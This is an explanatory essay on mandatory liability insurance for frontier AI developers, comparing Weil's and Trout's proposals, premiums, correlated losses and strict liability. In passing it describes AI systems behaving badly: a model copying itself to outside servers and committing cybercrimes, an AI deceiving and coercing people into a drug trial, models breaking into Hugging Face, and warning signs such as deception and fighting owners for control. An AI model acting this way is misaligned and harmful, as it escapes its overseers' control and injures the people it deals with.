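# Mandatory catastrophic-risk insurance for frontier AI developers

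## Why a developer might be required to insure, and how insurance works

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Several scholars propose requiring these companies to carry liability insurance, or post some other guarantee of payment, against catastrophic harm that their models do to other people. Such requirements, usually called mandates, are common outside AI. Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry liability cover, and Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, notes that contractors and nuclear operators must also show that they can pay for the harm they might cause.

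Supporters of mandatory insurance want it to provide money for victims after a disaster and to make developers more careful before one. Insurers would need enough capital to cover losses that are rare, huge and can hit many policyholders at once. They would also need to judge how risky each developer is, so that riskier developers pay higher premiums and have a reason to take more care. If no insurer will sell the required cover, the mandate in effect bans the activity.

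### What a mandate would have to specify

A legislature would first have to define which developers must buy insurance. The usual criterion is the amount of computation used to train a model, since this can be measured before anyone knows what the model can do. The legislature would then have to decide which harms the insurance must cover and how much coverage to require. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would require only a few developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophic risks, with a policy limit (the most an insurer will pay) of about $2 billion or more. Weil would have policies cover a developer's whole operation rather than particular models.

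The law must also specify whether the duty to insure begins with a large training run, the release of a model, or simply operating as a frontier developer. A duty that begins at release would not cover accidents during testing. Trout gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

Insurance is one form of financial security, which means accepted proof that money will be available to pay claims. The forms differ in who ultimately pays for an accident.

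| Form | Who pays the victims | Who bears the loss in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from an outside insurer | The insurer | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Surety bond | A surety company, if the developer does not pay | The developer, which must repay the surety; the surety if the developer is bankrupt |
| Letter of credit | A bank, on demand | The developer; the bank if the developer is bankrupt |
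| Trust fund | A trustee, from money the developer has set aside | The developer |
| Test of the firm's own assets | The developer | The developer |
| Pure captive (an insurer that the developer owns and that insures only the developer) | The captive | The developer's own corporate group |

Trout would not accept pure captives because an outsider has a reason to check on a developer only if the outsider stands to lose money. Many statutes let firms combine insurance with their own assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) describes the typical rule, which requires a firm's insurance cover and available assets to add up to a set amount. A developer with $50 billion of available assets could therefore meet a $2 billion requirement without buying any insurance.

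### Liability comes first

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes to someone else. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes it from cover for the policyholder's own losses, such as when an AI agent damages its user's data. If the developer owes nothing, its liability insurer owes nothing either, whatever the size of the policy. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Liability and Insurance Comments* to a California working group whose draft report, as they read it, had suggested that insurance could be enough on its own. They argue that if gaps in the law, federal preemption or safe harbors shield developers from claims, insurance no longer reflects the risk, even where a statute makes it compulsory.

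Whether a developer owes damages can depend on the liability rule. Under negligence, a developer owes damages only if it took less care than the law demands. Under strict liability, it owes damages whenever its activity causes the harm, however careful it was. Suppose a model helps an attacker shut down a regional power grid, and the developer had run every safety test that its competitors run. A negligence claim might well fail, because courts in practice tend to compare a defendant with the best practices of its industry, as Trout notes, so an industry with low standards has low liability. A strict-liability claim would depend on whether the model caused the blackout, regardless of the developer's care.

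A current example of strict liability is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in July. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect because, according to the institute's accompanying summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the evidence is inside the developers' labs. The bill would apply to companies that have conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and that control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm, defined as 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

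The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or provide any other financial security. It makes every frontier developer that contributed to the model liable for the whole loss, with a right to recover shares from the others, so more than one company's assets can be available to pay a claim. Victims would not be compensated for losses exceeding those assets.

### The judgment-proof problem

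A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Damages beyond what it can pay give it no extra reason to be careful. In the simplest case in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats that accident exactly like one that would cost $30,000.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion of assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. These figures are invented, but real disasters have been both smaller and larger. Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion of damage, according to an article in Lawfare, and Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Expected harm is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year.

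Suppose a project creates $1 billion a year in expected harm but exposes its developer to only $50 million a year in expected liability. A precaution that halves the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $25 million a year to the developer. If the precaution costs $100 million a year, the developer has a financial reason to skip it, even though the benefit to society is five times the cost. The gap also distorts the decision to take on the project. If the project brings in $60 million a year, it looks profitable to the developer even though the expected harm far exceeds that amount.

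In Shavell's notation, *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident given that care, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The best *x* for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability, the firm minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) · min(*y*, *h*), because after an accident it pays the smaller of its assets and the harm. When *y* is below *h*, each dollar of care saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends too little on care.

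Shavell found the problem milder under negligence than under strict liability. A firm that meets the legal standard of care avoids liability altogether under negligence, whereas under strict liability more care only lowers its chance of having to pay. His model assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper that takes up his analysis, reverses the ranking when care costs money. That is the more natural assumption for AI, where spending on precautions goes largely to salaries and computing time. Care is also slightly cheaper for a judgment-proof firm when it costs money, because the firm would lose that money in court anyway if an accident happened. Shavell notes that this discount matters less as the chance of harm falls, and at one in a thousand it is close to nothing.

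A judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure voluntarily. If the developer in the example bought $1 trillion of cover, 95% of the expected payout would be for harm its victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average profit buys no cover, and a more cautious firm buys cover only if its assets exceed a certain level. This is the classic argument for making insurance compulsory. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that a mandate prevents adverse selection, in which the safest firms stay uninsured and leave insurers with the riskiest.

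The judgment-proof argument is weaker for the largest companies. In his 2025 article, Trout puts the most cover that any one company can assemble commercially at about $20 billion, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that a liability of that size would leave Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon unable to pay. Smaller developers looked much more exposed when he wrote. For these four companies, then, the argument applies only to losses bigger than private insurance covers. Trout rests his case for a mandate mainly on other grounds, such as the race for market share and overconfident founders.

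### What goes into a premium

An insurance premium starts with the expected loss. For a policy with a $2 billion limit and a 0.1% yearly chance of paying out in full, that is $2 million a year. The insurer adds its expenses, such as brokers' commissions, inspections and claims handling. It must also hold capital in case the policy pays out that year, and the premium has to include a return for the investors who risk that capital.

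The insurer then adds a charge for uncertainty. If the evidence on this policy is consistent with any yearly chance of loss between 0.05% and 1%, the expected loss is between $1 million and $20 million, and a prudent insurer will charge toward the top of that range. Weil sees a benefit in this charge because a developer could lower it by making its systems easier to examine.

Insurers often quote the premium as a share of the policy limit. Trout says 0.05% to 0.5% is typical for cyber policies and 0.3% to 3% for policies that cover technology companies' professional mistakes. He calls anything above 10% exorbitant.

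### Pooling, correlation and reinsurance

The capital charge can be very small or very large, depending on whether policyholders have losses separately or together. For example, an insurer might have 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss, and investors who want 5% a year on the capital they put at risk.

| | 1,000 independent risks | 1,000 risks that fail together |
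|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Ordinary year | Around 10 losses | No losses |
| Bad year | More than 20 losses, less than once in 500 years | 1,000 losses, once in 100 years |
| Money needed to survive nearly any year | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed beyond the expected loss | $100 million | $9.9 billion |
| Premium per policy, before expenses | $105,000 | $595,000 |

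Pooling helps with the independent risks, because good and bad luck cancel out across the group, but not with the correlated ones. Correlation also makes premiums less responsive to improvements in safety. If every policyholder halved its risk, an independent pool could cut its premiums by about half. The correlated pool would still need nearly $10 billion on standby, so its premium would fall by only about 8% if investors kept the same terms. A very expensive policy can therefore give its holder little reason to become safer.

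AI losses may be correlated because many businesses build on the same few models. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) distinguishes ordinary claims, which arise customer by customer, from a systemic event such as a faulty model update that hits every customer of one provider. Ordinary claims average out as the number of customers grows, but the systemic loss only gets larger. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who worries that insurers may be able to absorb one client's large loss but cannot easily price the failure of an AI provider on which many clients depend.

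Requiring the developers themselves to insure is also difficult because there are so few of them. Trout lists the textbook conditions for an insurable risk, which include many independent and similar policyholders and a calculable chance of loss. Half a dozen companies that train similar models by similar methods are too small a pool for losses to average out, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the chance of one.

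Insurers cope with small pools partly by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance. An insurer might keep the first $100 million of a loss and pass the next $400 million to reinsurers, who also cover risks such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. An AI disaster is unlikely to happen in the same year as a great earthquake, so the same capital can back both risks and each policy has to pay for less of it. Reinsurance therefore raises capacity, the total cover that the industry is willing and able to provide for a risk.

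It does not make correlated losses independent, and the capital behind it is finite. Trout puts the surplus of US property and casualty insurers, roughly their assets minus what they owe, at about $1.1 trillion. The $1 trillion disaster in the example would use up nearly all of that surplus, which also backs the policies on American homes, cars and businesses.

### Moral hazard, and why cover can raise or lower care

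Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers can counter it with a deductible, which leaves the first part of every loss with the policyholder. They can also inspect a developer before and during the policy and base the premium on what they find. They can attach conditions, such as requirements for guarding models against theft or containing them during tests, and they can refuse to sell or renew cover.

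If the developer breaks a condition of its policy, the insurer may refuse to pay a claim. The threat of refusal encourages care, but an actual refusal would leave victims with only the developer's own assets to claim against. A mandate meant to compensate victims would therefore probably have to limit the insurer's right to refuse. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* concedes that insurers' standard tools reduce moral hazard but don't eliminate it.

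Shavell illustrates both possible outcomes with an electric utility that has $200 million of its own money and runs a nuclear plant that could do $1 billion of harm. Without insurance, the utility can lose only $200 million. If the law makes it buy a $1 billion policy, and the insurer can see how well it trains its operators and prices the policy to match, the utility has reason to train them as though the full $1 billion were its own. If the insurer cannot see the training, the utility saves nothing by paying for it. In the formal model, compulsory full cover produces the ideal level of care when insurers can observe care and no care when they cannot.

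The same reasoning applies to developers. The table below shows how much halving a 0.1% risk is worth per year to a developer with $20 billion of cover on top of its own assets and a premium equal to the expected loss.

| Developer's assets and possible harm | Value to society | Value to developer, uninsured | Insured, premium follows care | Insured, premium ignores care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion; $20 billion of harm | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |
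| $50 billion; $1 trillion of harm | $500 million | $25 million | $35 million | $25 million |
| $1 billion; $1 trillion of harm | $500 million | $0.5 million | $10.5 million | $0.5 million |

If a rich developer could pay for a loss itself, insurance can at best match the incentive to take precautions that liability already gave, and at worst remove it. Insurance helps most when a small developer faces a vast loss. The developer's incentive then grows twentyfold, but still equals only about 2% of what the precaution is worth to society. These calculations cover only the problem of developers being unable to pay the damages they owe, and leave out other failings that Trout hopes insurers would correct, such as overconfidence.

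Whether insurance makes developers more careful depends largely on whether insurers can tell how careful a developer is, and scholars disagree about whether they can. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that they mostly cannot, based on the record of cyber insurance. Few insurers employ the necessary experts, clients resist intrusive assessments, and there is little agreement on which AI safeguards work. Insurers can also reduce the claims they pay without reducing the harm, for example by bringing lawyers in early to keep damaging information out of later lawsuits.

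Weil replies that insurers can hire the specialists and set prices based on training compute, safety evaluations and the scope of deployment, all of which are visible before any loss. His reply is convincing on the cost of inspection, since an insurer risking $2 billion on one of a handful of clients can afford a thorough audit. The shortage of proven safeguards is harder to answer, because an auditor cannot reward good practice that nobody has identified. Trout thinks strict liability would help with the problem of the lawyers, since it leaves them fewer arguments for defeating a claim.

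Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites Cohen and Dehejia (2004), which found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. He also cites Boomhower (2019), a study of oil and gas drilling, as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. The car insurance result fits Shavell's model, since insurers at that time could rarely see how their customers drove.

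## Two proposed mandates for frontier developers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance business called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, have each designed a detailed mandate. Weil would have insurers take over auditing developers. Trout would use the law to push the industry into creating a single specialized insurer. Weil's design grew out of earlier attempts to make developers pay for disasters so large that no court could collect the damages afterwards.

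### Charging developers for near misses

The economist Robin Hanson made one of these proposals in a blog post, *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson was less worried about this than some people, but he wanted a policy that would cost little if the danger was small and help a lot if it was large. He reasoned that such a specific disaster should have many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans from its owners and fails. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, they would also work harder to avoid the disaster.

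Hanson's formula for the damages is *D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*. *H* is the harm to the victims, lawmakers choose *M* and *F*, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, among them self-improvement, intentional deception and fighting the owner for control. If *M* is $10 million and *F* is 2, the owner of an AI that does $5 million of harm and shows four of the signs would owe $240 million. With all eight signs, the owner would owe $3.84 billion. Liability would be strict, and owners would have to carry insurance to prove that they could pay. A blog reply, also titled *Foom Liability*, at first took the proposal for a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence, but came to prefer it to a pause and suggested compulsory cover of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious labs.

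Weil's January 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, kept compulsory insurance and liability for near misses but dropped the checklist. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said he dropped it because several of the signs come in degrees and Hanson's formula gives them all equal weight. Weil instead bases punitive damages (damages on top of compensation) on the size of the disaster that the developer risked. The developer would pay them when an AI causes a harm that a court can compensate, and the precautions against that harm would also have made an uncompensable disaster less likely.

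Weil's example, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), is an AI that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. Suppose that training and deploying this system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. Each plaintiff's punitive award would be

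*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

where *N* is the expected harm that nobody could ever sue for, *C*ₚ is this plaintiff's compensation and *C*ₜ is the total compensation that the developer should expect to owe. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uncompensable risk. If a precaution that halves the injury also halves the risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If it cuts the risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average across all the compensable injuries.

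Weil does not specify a dollar value for extinction. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US regulators use, 8 billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion. Suppose that amount is divided among 20 patients who each suffered $1 million of harm. Ten were deceived, with an *E*ₚ of 1, and ten were hurt by ordinary dosing errors, with an *E*ₚ of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. Each deceived patient would receive about $6.7 billion and each of the others about $1.3 billion. The developer therefore has far more to gain from fixing the deception than from fixing the dosing errors.

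The awards depend on *N*, which a jury would have to set at the value a reasonable developer should have estimated at the time. Weil suggests evaluations that measure whether the system could cause a catastrophe in a particular way and, if so, how likely it would be to do so. He admits that this is hard, but argues in a commentary for LawAI that any program to reduce AI risk relies on such an estimate, openly or not. This is only partly true, because a regulator can act on a rough belief that the risk is serious, whereas a jury needs a number. If the experts disagree by a factor of ten, the bill in the drug trial could be $80 billion or $8 billion.

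An $80 billion bill could also exceed what a developer can pay, which is the problem near-miss damages were meant to solve. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at about $10 billion. A developer with $50 billion of its own and $10 billion of cover could pay at most $60 billion, so the remaining $20 billion would add no deterrence. The mechanism works better for smaller risks. At one chance in 100 million, the bill would be $800 million, which a large developer could pay. Near-miss damages would probably also need new legislation, since US courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness.

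In the 2024 plan, compulsory insurance was meant to stop a developer from going ahead until it had persuaded an insurer to cover it. The prospect of damages does not deter executives who think the danger is imaginary, but an insurer that would have to pay the damages is likely to be more cautious. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the paper, says the required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, which the developer would have to predict before training and measure before deployment. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), which has several co-authors from the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa and its research arm, also combined insurance mandates with wider punitive damages, and suggested that insurers might underwrite liability for near misses too.

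### Weil's mandate: the insurer as auditor

In 2024 Weil described a mandate in which a regulator would identify the worst harm a system might do and require enough insurance to cover it. His July 2026 essay proposes less coverage and gives the insurer a more specific role. It responds to a rival plan, taken up by several legislatures, in which the state licenses private auditors and each developer chooses and pays one to certify that its models are safe. Weil objects that auditors who depend on repeat business have a reason to be lenient, and that developers can shop around for the most lenient one. Credit-rating agencies were in the same position before the 2008 financial crisis. The state could revoke the licenses of lax auditors, but it would need technical expertise to identify them, and the plan uses private auditors because the state lacks that expertise.

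Weil would replace the auditor with an insurer. He bases the idea partly on the history of Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned and needed reliable tests of electrical equipment.

Under his scheme, the state would set the minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers were solvent and followed the usual conduct rules. No official would have to judge whether a model was safe. The developer would buy a one-year policy covering its whole operation. Before offering terms, the insurer would examine the developer's models and how customers would use them, or pay an outside evaluator to do so. The insurer could later require the developer to fix any safety problems it found as a condition of further cover.

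Ordinary model updates would not reopen the policy, but a new frontier training run, capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated, or an open-weights release would. In an open-weights release, a developer publishes the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can run or alter it. Weil compares this arrangement with workers' compensation, where insurers charge on an estimated payroll and settle the difference at the end of the year. An insurer can collect a premium shortfall months later, but published weights can't be recalled, so the open-weights trigger would help only if the developer had to wait for the insurer's answer before releasing. Weil does not spell out such a duty.

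The mandate covers only what Weil calls the insurable layer, the harms that private capital can pay for, though he gives no dollar figure. Above that layer, he concedes, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. An insurer that would go bankrupt at $20 billion of claims loses no more in a $1 trillion disaster, and such a disaster is too unlikely to affect the premium much. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the extreme risks. The liability for false assessments must be enforceable before a disaster, because a bankrupt insurer cannot pay for a misleading report. For losses above the insurable layer, he looks to government backstops and to liability shared among rival developers, where each firm's share could depend on its riskiness (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

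Developers would still choose and pay their insurer, as they would have chosen and paid their auditor. Weil answers that an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims. This discipline weakens as claims become rarer. Suppose the true yearly chance of a major loss is 1%, and one insurer believes, or prefers to believe, that it is 0.1%. That insurer can undercut its rivals and has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim.

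### Trout's two mandates

Trout expects competing insurers to behave much like this if legislators write the mandate badly. He calls such a mandate "broad, shallow and permissive". It would apply to many developers and to businesses that deploy their models, cover mostly small and frequent harms, and require coverage limits of only about $100 million. Insurers could exclude whatever they liked, and almost any insurer could provide the coverage.

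Trout thinks developers could find cover in this market. Specialist insurers would compete to enter a new line of business and gather data on losses, but they would mostly wait to see what went wrong instead of studying the risk in advance. They would almost certainly exclude chemical, biological and nuclear harms and the failure of critical infrastructure. Even if the law forbade those exclusions, a $100 million limit would give insurers little reason to employ people solely to understand those harms. The largest companies would bypass the market and meet the requirement through their own pure captives.

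His preferred mandate is "narrow, deep and restrictive". It would require a few frontier developers to carry insurance with limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude infrastructure failures, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, or systemic failures of widely deployed AI agents. Coverage from pure captives would not satisfy the mandate, and insurers would need a high financial-strength rating, such as an A or better from AM Best.

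| | Trout's rejected mandate | Trout's preferred mandate | Weil's 2026 mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Harms | Mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes | Harms that private capital can pay for |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more | Set by the state, no figure given |
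| Eligible insurers | Almost any, including pure captives | Highly rated insurers, no pure captives | Insurers that meet solvency and conduct rules |
| Likely market | Competing insurers | One mutual or one compulsory pool | Competing insurers |

Trout's talks with insurers suggest that the private market cannot yet supply the second kind of policy. He expects that a few specialist insurers might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, so a developer would pay the entire limit in premiums within 10 to 17 years. If an insurer thought a full loss would come once in a century, the expected loss would be $3 million a year. The rest of the premium would reflect expenses, capital and, above all, uncertainty. Trout expects that insurers would probably not offer cover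 much above $500 million.

These impressions come from conversations, and a law requiring developers to buy insurance might attract more insurers. If the impressions are roughly right, though, Weil's insurable layer is currently about $500 million, a small fraction of the $10 billion policies he had in mind in 2024. Trout's minimum is four times the level at which he expects trouble. He set it that high deliberately because he thinks a requirement the ordinary market cannot meet would push the AI and insurance industries to build an institution that can. He does not want development to stop for lack of cover, whereas Weil says the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford its premium.

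### A mutual or a compulsory pool

Trout would encourage frontier developers to jointly set up a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. They would pay premiums into it and get back whatever it did not need for claims and expenses. Trout would also threaten them with a joint underwriting association, a pool in which many insurers share a risk that the ordinary market avoids. Insurance regulators would compel insurers to join, and developers would probably pay more than they would to their own mutual. Trout models both on institutions that insure nuclear power plants.

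A mutual, like a captive, lets the industry insure itself, but the incentives differ. When a developer owns its insurer outright, its own group bears every loss. In a mutual with six equal members, the other five bear five-sixths of any member's loss, so members have a reason to inspect one another, and each has engineers who can tell whether a safeguard is real. Trout notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers reducing harm involve mutuals. Members might still be lenient with each other in the hope of receiving the same treatment. The rating requirement would help, since an outside agency would give a lower rating to a mutual that charged its owners too little.

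Either institution would probably be a monopoly, which Trout counts as an advantage. Suppose a piece of safety research costs $30 million and saves each of five developers $10 million in expected losses. No developer would fund it alone, nor would an insurer that covers only one of them. An insurer that covers all five would save $50 million, so it has a reason to pay for the research. Competing insurers have less reason to do such research because rivals can copy the results and then take their clients. Weil, by contrast, relies on competition to make insurers price accurately. Trout's argument is stronger for catastrophic risk, because competition cannot correct a mistaken price that looks right after years without a catastrophe.

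Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer benefits from keeping the industry's safety practices undemanding. Trout accepts this and wants strict liability partly for that reason. Insurers with guaranteed customers might also lobby to narrow the liability they cover. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people oppose such limits, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that one study of the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found little evidence that the insurance lobby influenced them. However, none of those reforms involved an insurer with only a few clients, all very rich and in the same business.

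A compulsory pool would also solve more of the capital problem than a mutual. If six developers each needed $2 billion of cover, and all six could fail together, the insurer would need access to $12 billion, about 1% of the $1.1 trillion surplus of US property and casualty insurers. A compulsory pool could raise that much, so at this scale the obstacle is insurers' willingness more than their capital. A mutual starts with only its members' contributions. If each member contributed $333 million, it would hold $2 billion, enough to cover a disaster at one member but not one that struck several. It would have to buy reinsurance from the same companies that had declined to sell the cover, though they might be more willing to sell to a specialist that inspected its members.

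Trout has a professional stake in these arguments because his employer would presumably gain from a larger market for AI insurance, although he states that it did not fund the research. Neither the mutual nor the pool depends on trusting his claims about the benefits, but the price quotations rely on his account.

### What $2 billion adds to a developer's own assets

Victims can already claim against the developer, so how much a policy helps them depends on the developer's assets when the claims arrive. The table is based on a $500 billion loss and a $2 billion policy that pays in addition to all of the developer's assets.

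| Assets that victims can reach | Victims collect without cover | With cover | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $200 billion | $202 billion | 1% |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $22 billion | 10% |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | 100% |
| $200 million | $200 million | $2.2 billion | 1,000% |

A developer with enough money to cover a loss could pay in full without insurance, and Trout expects the technology giants could do so. He is less sure about the startups, whose mid-2025 finances he examined. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, but OpenAI's 2024 revenue was $3.7 billion and by one estimate it lost $5 billion that year. Trout thinks a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt either company unless investors put in more money, and would probably bankrupt smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere. He considers Elon Musk's company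 xAI safer, partly because of Musk's personal fortune. That fortune would help victims only if Musk chose to contribute it, since shareholders are not normally liable for their company's debts.

These valuations are a poor guide to what victims could collect after a catastrophe. They are also old for companies that grow so fast, and newer ones might make the leading startups look as financially solid as the giants. But investors value a developer mainly for its future profits, and after a disaster caused by one of its models, customers might leave and governments might order it to withdraw its products. Much of the developer's remaining value lies in its algorithms, brand and staff. Trout points out that such assets are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and that employees in California can leave for a rival at once because the state does not enforce non-compete clauses. Lenders with a claim on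 particular assets, such as chips, would be paid before the victims.

Suppose a startup worth $300 billion owns $10 billion of cash and equipment, and loses nearly all its other value in the month after a disaster. A $2 billion insurance policy would then raise the amount victims can collect by 20%, even though it equaled less than 1% of the company's value before the disaster. Large technology companies would probably lose a smaller share of their value, because most of their income comes from advertising, retail, software and cloud computing. If the disaster frightened people away from AI in general, even data centers would sell for less.

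An outside insurer would still have money if confidence in AI collapsed, so the case for cover is stronger than a comparison of balance sheets in ordinary times would suggest. The case for the mutual is weaker, because if it relied on members to top up its funds after a loss, it would be asking them for money just when their own value had collapsed. A mutual would be dependable only if it had collected the money beforehand, and had either invested it outside the industry or passed the risk to reinsurers.

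Even so, $2 billion is small compared with the cost of the disasters that motivate the mandate. For the largest developers, the case for the mandate has to rest on what the insurer does before a loss. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Musk would act very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident. An insurer does not share in the rewards of winning market share, so it has no reason to trade safety for speed.

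Trout's evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is suggestive. He cites press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. The survey measured opinions about the whole field, not what any developer spends. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can judge how careful an AI company is. Trout answers that even a crude premium, one that rises with the scale of the business and depends on the sectors it serves, would discourage developers from deploying too much too soon.

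If the insurance is meant to make insurers monitor developers, it matters whether the policy pays before or after the developer's own assets are used. According to Trout, Weil would have the policy pay only after those assets were gone, which keeps the developer fully exposed. Suppose a developer has $200 billion in assets, a 1% yearly chance of a covered loss of several billion dollars, and a 0.01% chance of one above $202 billion. A $2 billion policy that pays first has expected claims of about $20 million a year, while the same policy paying last has expected claims of $200,000. At $200,000, the insurer has little reason to pay for even one full-time engineer to monitor the developer. A rich developer's policy would therefore have to pay early, perhaps after a deductible, which would reduce the developer's own incentive to take care. This conflict nearly disappears for a startup with few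 assets, because the policy starts to pay at a low level of loss under either arrangement.

### Whether precautions against small harms prevent large ones

Weil argues that the precautions that reduce insurable losses are "largely the same measures" that reduce uninsurable ones. He does not claim that insurers will price the extreme risks. The precautions he lists are tighter security against model theft, stronger containment during tests and deployment, and closer monitoring of what AI agents do. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident involved weakened safeguards and a breach of containment, which he argues would also be part of the worst scenarios.

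The claim is plausible for these particular measures. Preventing the theft of a model keeps thieves from using it for either small frauds or biological attacks. But developers and insurers can reduce ordinary insurance claims in many other ways, such as limiting how much money an agent may spend, making a chatbot refer medical questions to a doctor or writing tighter contracts with business customers. Such measures might halve a developer's routine claims without changing the chance of a catastrophe. Their elasticity in Weil's 2024 formula is close to zero.

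The formula exists because the overlap varies, and Weil was more cautious about that overlap in 2024 than in 2026. Replying to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agreed that liability might lead companies to eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. A company might, for example, train a model until it stopped misbehaving in the situations that produce claims, without learning whether it would misbehave in others. He also said that his framework would not work very well if developers expected warning shots to be rare.

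An insurer's own arithmetic shows why the overlap has to carry so much weight. Imagine two precautions that each cost $3 million a year:

- Better access controls cut the yearly chance of a $500 million incident from 2% to 1%. They save the insurer $5 million a year.
- More thorough containment cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. It saves society $500 million a year, but an insurer with a $2 billion limit saves only $1 million.

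The insurer will insist on the access controls and ignore the containment, unless the containment also prevents enough smaller incidents to pay for itself. Near-miss damages would help by making an incident that came close to disaster more expensive than one that did not. Weil still wants them. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a notice for his February talk, lists them with strict liability and compulsory insurance, and the July essay mentions them again. He presents the insurance scheme as worthwhile without them, which is harder to accept for the extreme risks than for the insurable ones.

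Trout also relies on overlap, but his policy depends on it less. It pays only for named catastrophes, so the insurer would concentrate on attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and runaway agents. The precautions against a $2 billion blackout are probably much the same as those against a $200 billion one. A policy on a developer's whole operation, such as Weil's, would also produce many routine claims, and an insurer might reasonably give them most of its attention.

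### Geistfeld's objection to strict liability

Weil and Trout both want strict liability for at least some AI harms. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Mark Geistfeld argues that scholars who favor strict liability have left out part of its cost. Geistfeld is a law professor at New York University and the reporter for a project on civil liability for AI, so his view may influence courts.

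The usual argument for strict liability is that AI systems are too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect. Geistfeld accepts that such proof may be hard, but objects that many victims already have their own insurance. A patient injured by a medical AI may have health insurance that pays for the hospital. If the company that sold the AI is strictly liable, its liability insurer pays for the same injury. Patients pay for both policies, through their health premiums and the price of the product. Strict liability would multiply such cases. It could therefore make AI safer and still leave people worse off, if the extra insurance cost them more than the extra safety was worth.

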